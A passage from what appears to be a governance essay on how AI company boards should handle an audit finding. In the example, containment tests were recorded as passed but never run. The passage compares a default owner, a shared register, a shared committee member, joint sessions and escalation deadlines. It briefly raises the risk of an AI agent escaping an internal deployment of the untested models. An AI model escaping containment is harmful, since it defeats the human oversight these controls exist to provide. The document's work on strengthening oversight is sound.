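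These failures are plausible, but better directors could avoid them. An experienced audit committee chair would ask what happened to the two deployments even though the summary no longer mentions them. Shared reports also give two chairs the chance to phone the chief executive on March 3, which neither single-committee arrangement does here. The outcome is still poor because each chair has a good reason to think they needn't call.

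When a finding arrives 21 days before a release, the release will usually come before either committee's next regular meeting. If a committee meets every 90 days and the finding arrives at random, the chance of a regular meeting in those 21 days is 23% (21 divided by 90). If the two committees' calendars are unrelated, the chance that at least one meets is 41%.

In all three versions, the untested models also stay in use inside the company, so an agent could escape from an internal deployment even if the company postponed the release. Someone has to order the tests or stop people from using the models.

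### A default owner and one register

A board could make the safety committee responsible for every finding about a control in the safety framework until the audit committee agrees in writing to take it over. Then, even when both committees receive the report, the safety committee could not leave the missing tests to the audit committee on April 13. Staff would probably run the tests that week, as they do when only the safety committee receives the report, but that would still be more than three weeks after the release.

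The rule works better if the auditors split the finding in two. The safety committee would handle the missing tests, and the audit committee would handle the false records and the search for others. If the safety committee had already relied on one of those records to clear the release, the audit committee should also judge the safety committee's response.

A single register of findings would mainly help with the meeting on May 11. Boeing's safety committee saw stamping rated a moderate risk, while the audit committee saw it in a high-priority category. With a shared register, both committees would see the same rating and the auditors' own description: "containment test recorded as passed but not run, two of eight deployments". Management could add a reply but couldn't replace that description with "records incomplete". The entry would stay open until the auditors confirmed that the tests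 had taken place.

The register wouldn't stop the March 22 release if directors only looked at it before their regular meetings. It would be more useful for slow problems like Boeing's, because it could show that a finding had stayed open through three annual reports while management's list of improvements kept growing. Directors would then have to ask what management would do differently, instead of accepting another plan.

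### A shared member and joint sessions

A director who sits on both committees would know on May 11 that the safety committee had not asked anyone to run the tests. If the committees shared reports, the director could correct the audit committee's mistake before it closed the finding. The repair would happen sooner only if the director also acted between meetings, for example by phoning both chairs on March 3.

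Some research suggests that shared members could help. Behrmann and colleagues report that directors who sit on several committees are more prominent and influential on the board, which would help a shared member persuade two chairs to act. *The Effect of Characteristics and Overlap Membership of Risk Oversight Committee* examines listed banks from 2013 to 2017 in Indonesia, where overlapping membership is very common. Banks whose risk committees had more expertise and competence had lower credit risk. This suggests that a board should choose a shared member who understands the subject, although bad loans are very different from false test records.

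A shared member can also become the only person who connects the two committees. GARP, an association of risk managers, warns that some large banks rely too heavily on one or two members of their risk committees to ask difficult questions. If the shared member in the example is ill in April or trusts the head of infrastructure too much, the safeguard fails. Extra duties may also leave that director less time to read either committee's papers. Anthropic's committees probably share members already, so the company may have this safeguard and its weaknesses without having planned it.

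Joint sessions bring the two committees together, which makes it harder for each to assume that the other is acting. But an annual session in January would come ten months after the finding. Even if sessions were held every 90 days, there would be a 77% chance that none fell within the 21-day window. Joint sessions are better suited to follow-up after the urgent repair. Two false records among eight are a reason to doubt the company's other safety records, and both committees need to hear from the auditors how far the problem might extend.

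### A deadline for escalation to the full board

Of these safeguards, only a deadline reliably changes what happens before March 22. For example, the board could adopt a rule for any required safety test that staff recorded as complete but did not run. The chief audit executive would have to tell both committee chairs within two days, and staff would have to run the test or stop using the model within seven days. If they did neither, the full board would have to hold a call within two more days. Nobody could use the false record to support a release in the meantime.

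In the example, the chairs would hear about the finding on March 3, and management would have until March 8 to run the tests. If it missed that date, the board would meet by March 10, 12 days before the planned release. Management would probably run the tests before then, because that is much easier than explaining to the whole board why it hasn't. The rule would work much the same whichever committee was responsible for the finding.

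The deadline must be for fixing the problem, because a committee can meet a deadline for discussion by discussing the finding and leaving it with someone else. Boeing's 24-hour target covered serious incidents and regulatory actions, but directors learned about the false stamps mainly through periodic reports, which could keep describing new plans for as long as the problem lasted.

Too many urgent calls would make directors take them less seriously. If auditors produce 60 findings a year and a tenth trigger the rule, the board has at most six calls, but if half do, it could have 30. Defence lawyers in the second Boeing case argued similarly in 2025 that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". The rule should therefore depend on facts that auditors can establish quickly, such as a missing test or log, a disabled safeguard or a false record, rather than on whether a finding is "high"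 or "medium", which managers can dispute for weeks.

The rule also has to specify who counts as the full board. Anthropic's board includes the chief executive and the president, so its non-executive directors should be able to speak to the auditors without them. At OpenAI, the foundation's board is the better choice for a finding that affects a release, because its safety committee can halt the release. The commercial company's directors also need to know, because their company employs the people who have to run the tests.
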